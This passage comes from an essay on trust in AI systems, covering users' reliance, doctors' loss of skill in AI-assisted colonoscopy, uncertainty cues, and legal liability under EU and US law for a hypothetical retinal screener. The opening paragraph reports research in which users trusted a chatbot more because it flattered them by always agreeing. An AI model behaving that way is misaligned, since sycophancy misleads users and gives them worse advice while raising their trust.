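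Cheng and colleagues couldn't show that trust rose as accuracy fell, because a quarrel rarely has one correct answer. But participants trusted the model more for behaving like a friend who hears only one side and always agrees, and such a friend is usually a bad adviser. Developers who choose between versions of a model by asking users which they prefer may therefore make it less trustworthy while increasing users' trust in it. A chatbot that explained an eye-screening result to a frightened patient would have far more opportunity to flatter than a screener that returns only "refer" or "don't refer".

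### Losing the skill to notice mistakes

Regular use may also make people worse at judging a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

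One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But patients weren't randomly assigned, so the later ones may have been healthier or different in some other way. A fall over three months also doesn't show that the loss lasts. This is the only direct evidence of lost skill that the review found, so we should treat it as a warning rather than an established effect.

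Even if doctors do lose skill by using the AI, patients may be better off with it overall. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. The loss of skill would matter when the system was unavailable or wrong.

Losing skill would also distort what doctors learned from experience. Suppose an AI system misses ten of every 100 adenomas (the figures are invented). A doctor with her skills intact notices six of these misses, but after a year of relying on the system she notices only four. Because she has become worse at checking the system, it will seem to her to make a third fewer mistakes, and she will trust it more even though it hasn't changed.

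### What helps people trust the right answers

Telling users when a model is unsure seems to help them judge how far to trust it. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's confidence in those answers was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

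However, the participants' own answers didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Doubt is more useful to a nurse, who can take another photograph or send the patient to a specialist. The method also depends on the model's internal confidence being accurate, which someone has to test.

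Telling people about a system's record has had mixed effects. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a device that helps soldiers tell whether a target is a friend or an enemy. People who hadn't been told how reliable it was trusted and used it less than people who had, so publishing test results can prevent underuse as well as overconfidence. But in a 1994 study, information about a system gave people a more accurate view of its reliability and had little effect on whether they took its advice.

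Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, making an estimate first seemed to help people correct the model's mistakes. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea directly with 199 people who used an AI's suggestions to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they immediately saw it with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced these mistakes, so a company that wants satisfied customers may be reluctant to sell them.

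Peters and Visser argue that designers should aim for a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust, instead of treating one as the absence of the other. A nurse can be willing to rely on a screener and still watch for reasons not to. Peters and Visser cite a recommendation to show users a system's past performance, its limitations and examples of its failures. For the retinal screener, this could mean a short training session with blurred photographs that the software had wrongly cleared. The session would show the nurse errors that go unnoticed in her ordinary work, but a clinic would have to test whether she then caught more of them.

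### When experience is good evidence

Experience is good evidence of a system's reliability when users see many cases and learn quickly and completely how they turned out, and when the system keeps behaving the same way. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out similar conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a regular environment and long practice with feedback. Weather forecasters have both, because they forecast every day and find out the next day whether it rained.

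A doctor who dictates notes to transcription software is in a similar position. She reads the text minutes later, while she still remembers what she said, and within a month she will probably know which drug names it gets wrong. Radiologists who use software to mark suspicious areas have only part of this advantage, because they can check the marked areas at a glance but not the areas it missed.

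Judges who use risk scores get little feedback on their decisions, since they may wait two years for an outcome and get none for the prisoners they detain. A judge who always followed the score could spend a whole career without discovering that it was too harsh. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) presents a statistical method for comparing judges alone, algorithms alone and judges with algorithms. Such a comparison needs data from many cases, which an individual judge can't collect from their own work.

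Chatbots give their users plenty of practice and sometimes immediate feedback, for example when a program runs or doesn't. But chatbots perform unevenly across tasks, and Karnatak and colleagues warn that users may not notice when they have gone beyond what a system can do. A lawyer who has checked a hundred of a chatbot's summaries has good evidence about its summaries, but much weaker evidence about whether the cases it cites exist.

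Updates can make even a careful user's judgment of a system out of date. The nurse needed about 1,000 patients to tell the two screeners apart. At 200 patients a month, that takes five months, even if she hears about every missed case. If the maker releases a new version every four months, she will always be judging the current version partly by the record of an old one.

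## Who is answerable in law when a tested system causes harm

When a patient loses her sight after a screener has cleared her, none of the four views alone settles who is legally answerable. Rules about which systems companies may sell mostly require tested performance, data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation, and compensation law determines who must pay for an injury. Some of the European rules are so new that they don't apply yet.

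| Law | What it mainly demands | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Tested performance, information for users and human oversight | Start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of individual decisions | Started in August 2026, but probably has little effect before December 2027 |
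| EU data protection law | Explanation and a chance to challenge | In force |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| US medical device law | Tested performance | In force |
| US malpractice and product liability law | Compensation | In force, mostly as state law |

### The EU AI Act

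The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring loan applicants or assisting judges. Annex III lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they belong to products that already need an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I. A retinal screener is in the second group because it is a medical device.

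These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The medical device industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone. It didn't get this, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), but the European Commission may limit particular duties where device law already protects people equally well.

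The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore use today's screener for many years without these duties applying to it. The EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence, would still apply.

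*Article 15*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout a system's life, but gives no figures. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, it specifies what should stay stable but sets no tolerance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, so their late arrival held up the whole scheme.

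The maker must also declare the system's accuracy to the organisations that use it. A maker who was free to choose the most flattering test could mislead them. IDx-DR, for example, scored higher in the laboratory than in clinics. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* reduces this problem by requiring the instructions to state the accuracy that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Information that helps to explain an output is required only "where applicable". The Act therefore makes test results compulsory but doesn't ban opaque systems.

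Under *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their outputs and stop them. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since training didn't fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from this bias. The maker can add an on-screen warning, but the clinic decides how many patients a nurse must see in an hour. For a screener that works without a doctor, oversight will probably mean auditing its results and letting staff refer a patient it has cleared.

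Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning propose than to an account of the model's calculations. The right would help a loan applicant but not a patient cleared by a retinal screener, because it covers only the uses in Annex III. *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) mentions a "right to explanation" among the consequences of classifying medical devices as high-risk, but the wording of Article 86 doesn't support this for devices that are high-risk only through Annex I.

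Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, which is odd because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and older systems are exempt until someone redesigns them. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. A rejected applicant would do better to use data protection law, which takes priority over Article 86 where both give a right to an explanation, as an AlgoSoc commentary points out.

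### What a credit company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the phrase meant in practice.

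According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with an income €300 a month higher.

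A company can work this out for an opaque model by changing the income in her file and running the model again, so the ruling is easier to satisfy than Rudin's demand for an interpretable model. The ruling also seems to exclude made-up reasons and approximations that misstate which data the model used, because the explanation must describe what the company "actually applied".

Such an explanation can still leave out the most useful fact. Suppose the customer would also have passed if the company had removed an unpaid bill that belonged to someone else. If the company mentioned only her income, its explanation would be true, but she wouldn't know there was a mistake to correct. Identifying the data would show her the bill, so the Court's requirement to do this is at least as important as its suggestion about different results.

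In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court also held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which checks the claim of secrecy and decides how much the customer may see.

The Court ruled on people's right to understand and challenge an automated decision, so Dun & Bradstreet would have owed the customer the same explanation however accurate its scores were.

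### The revised Product Liability Directive

Since 1985 EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. But injured people had to prove the defect with evidence that the manufacturer usually held, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product at all. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the earlier law and counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

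The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old law continues to cover earlier products. Member states must pass the necessary national laws by that date. If a state is late, a patient there generally can't rely on the Directive itself to sue a private company.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

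- the maker fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

Another presumption is especially relevant to opaque systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but a maker who can't explain what its system did will find it harder to prove that the system worked properly.

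The AI Act's delay weakens the presumption that arises when a maker breaches safety rules. A breach of Article 15 would trigger it, but that article won't apply until August 2028. Until then, patients harmed by a screener will have to point to a breach of the medical device rules to rely on the presumption.

Makers remain liable for defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. They can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some states may remove this defence. A maker whose screener relied on a camera's dark edge would have trouble using this defence, since researchers have described such shortcuts for years and know how to look for them.

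Evidence about a group of products can also be enough to prove a defect. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, the Court of Justice held that if such devices belong to a group that fails unusually often, each can count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. A screener that misses far more patients than its maker declared might be defective for the same reason.

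### How US device law treats tests and explanations

By 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared more than 350 medical devices that use AI, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022). Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This can require much less evidence than a new trial would. There is also a risk that performance declines over successive clearances. If each new screening device could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth new device could be ten points less sensitive than the original.

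IDx-DR had no predecessor it could be compared with, so the FDA reviewed it under a different procedure for new devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA then wrote requirements for later devices of the same type. Makers must test sensitivity, specificity and how often positive and negative results are correct under the expected conditions of use. They must also measure how repeatable the results are, train operators to take good photographs and test whether the training works. The label must summarise the results with confidence intervals and describe the patients in the trial.

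These requirements resemble London's list more than Rudin's. The maker must describe its algorithm to the FDA, but nobody has to explain to a patient why the screener cleared her. But they fall short of London's list because they don't include a trial showing that patients keep more of their sight.

Explanation matters more for software that is exempt from FDA review. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Congress thus let a clinician's understanding replace FDA review, which is risky if clinicians check advice as poorly as several experiments suggest. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as a retinal screener.

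FDA authorisation doesn't always protect a maker from being sued. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block claims under state law, since equivalence to an older device isn't proof of safety. In 2008 it held that premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, does block many such claims. The law is less settled for devices authorised through the same route as IDx-DR.

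### Doctors who follow or override a system

Drabiak lists malpractice, lack of informed consent, the hospital's own failings and defective products as possible grounds for a claim after an AI error. In a malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the injury, so a wrong result isn't enough on its own. A doctor who used an authorised screener on a suitable patient, and followed its instructions, would have a good defence.

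The defence would be much weaker if the patient had complained of blurred vision or floaters, because the FDA said in 2018 that clinics shouldn't use IDx-DR for patients with such symptoms. A doctor who relied on a negative result anyway would have used the system outside the conditions in which it was tested.

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows a system's recommendation of an unusual treatment departs from normal care and may be liable if the patient is harmed. If she ignores the recommendation and gives normal care, she is probably not liable, even if the system was right. The incentive would change if following a well-tested system became normal care.

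Jurors may not reason this way. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care as more reasonable than those who rejected it. But when the system recommended non-standard care, rejecting its advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported a related experiment in 2025, in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist hadn't used AI, and 73% did when AI had found the bleed. Telling jurors how often the system raised false alarms made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. This is sensible, because ignoring an alarm that is usually false is a different kind of mistake from ignoring one that is nearly always right. The finding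 also gives hospitals a reason to keep records of false alarms.

Neither experiment can predict a real trial, where jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case for days. But the experiments suggest that overriding a system without recording why is risky for a doctor. The reason doesn't have to explain how the system works. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque systems with clinical guidelines and argue that a doctor can take proper care while using a system without an explanation.

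### A driver and a car maker share the blame

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made the car. George McGee was driving in Florida in 2019 with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

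Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because the system required him to watch the road and he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

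The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how a jury can treat human oversight. The jury held McGee mostly responsible because he had a duty to watch the road, but it didn't excuse the company, which had designed the system to rely on his attention. That is a better result than Elish's moral crumple zone, where the operator takes all the blame. A low average crash rate wouldn't have rebutted the claim, because the dispute was about a foreseeable misuse on a particular kind of road.

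Tesla had said it couldn't find important data about the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Under the new EU Directive, a court could presume a defect if a maker failed to disclose such evidence. The Directive would also let victims claim full compensation from the maker, even if a driver had contributed to the crash, and leave the maker to recover the driver's share. But victims in Europe would be unlikely to receive anything like $200 million in punitive damages.

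### When the retinal screener misses a patient

Suppose a clinic in an EU country starts using a newly released retinal screener in January 2027. In March, the screener clears a 50-year-old woman. Eighteen months later, she has lost much of the sight in one eye, and a specialist finds signs of disease in the photograph from March.

She should begin with the clinic. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her photograph and her result. If no staff member assessed the photograph, she can also argue that the clinic made an automated decision about her and owes her the kind of explanation that Dun & Bradstreet owed its customer. It isn't settled whether that ruling extends to medical screening. A useful answer would include which software version the clinic used, whether the photograph passed the quality check, and how often the screener misses patients like her.

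To get compensation from the clinic, she would normally have to prove negligence under national law, because the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The clinic would defend itself with its training records, its audits and evidence that it had followed the maker's instructions. Showing that it had told her to return if her sight changed would also help. In the United States, she would bring a malpractice claim and usually need an expert witness to describe what a competent clinic would have done.

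She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but she must prove that the screener was defective or show that one of the presumptions applies. She could ask the court to order disclosure of test results, complaints from other clinics and update records. In the United States, she could obtain similar documents once her lawsuit was under way. Which defendant she should pursue depends on why the screener missed her case.

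| Why the screener missed her | Most useful evidence | Who would probably have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph was blurred and staff should have retaken it | The photograph, the instructions and training records | The clinic, and perhaps the developer if the software should have rejected it |
| She had symptoms that made her unsuitable for screening | Her medical record | The clinic |
| An update made the screener less accurate | Results from both versions | The developer |
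| The screener worked as well as its maker had declared | The trial and later audits | Possibly nobody |

An update is harder to blame than it seems. Suppose the original version missed seven of every 100 patients with the disease, and the new one misses 12. At least five of those 12 patients would have been detected by the original version, but up to seven might not. The statistics therefore establish only a 42% chance that the update caused her missed diagnosis. In general, if the miss rate rises from *m*₀ to *m*₁, the guaranteed share is

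1 − *m*₀/*m*₁

This exceeds one half only if the miss rate has more than doubled. A court that required proof that the update was more likely than not to blame could reject her claim on these figures alone.

An expert can instead run the patient's photograph through the original and updated versions of the system. If the original detects the disease and the updated version doesn't, the update almost certainly caused the miss. This kind of test isn't possible with drugs, because nobody can repeat a patient's medical history with a different drug. It requires the developer to have kept the old version and the clinic to have kept the original photograph, so regulators have good reason to require both to be kept. The patient must also show, with medical evidence about her eye, that earlier treatment would have saved her sight.

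She can report the missed diagnosis to the regulator, but that is unlikely to get her compensation. EU authorities can investigate the screener, restrict it or order its withdrawal, and makers must report serious incidents to them. In the US, makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a serious injury. One report will seldom prove that a screener performs worse than declared, so the regulator needs reports from many clinics, along with the number of patients they screened.

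The company that certified the screener is also difficult to sue. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered the case of a German woman whose breast implants contained unapproved industrial silicone. It held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but had to act on evidence that they might break the rules. Whether the certifier owed her compensation was a matter for national law. The EU's newer device rules require surprise inspections, which makes it harder for a certifier to argue that it had no reason to look.

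The hardest case is the last one in the table. The clinic did everything correctly, and the woman was one of the nine in every 1,000 whom the screener was expected to miss. Her lawyer could point out that under the Directive, when a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court should consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The developer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfect detection from a screener with a published sensitivity of 93%. The developer's argument seems stronger to me, but it means that publishing an error rate more honestly may reduce what a company owes the patients affected by those errors.

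A contract could close this version of the responsibility gap. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for the AI's misdiagnoses and carry insurance. Another possibility is a no-fault fund, like the one the United States has used for vaccine injuries since 1988. Suppose one in 50 missed patients suffers serious loss of sight, and the fund pays €200,000 to each patient who does. With nine missed patients per 1,000 screened, the fund would need €36 per screening, plus running costs. If it charged developers according to their measured miss rates, a developer that halved its miss rate would pay half as much.
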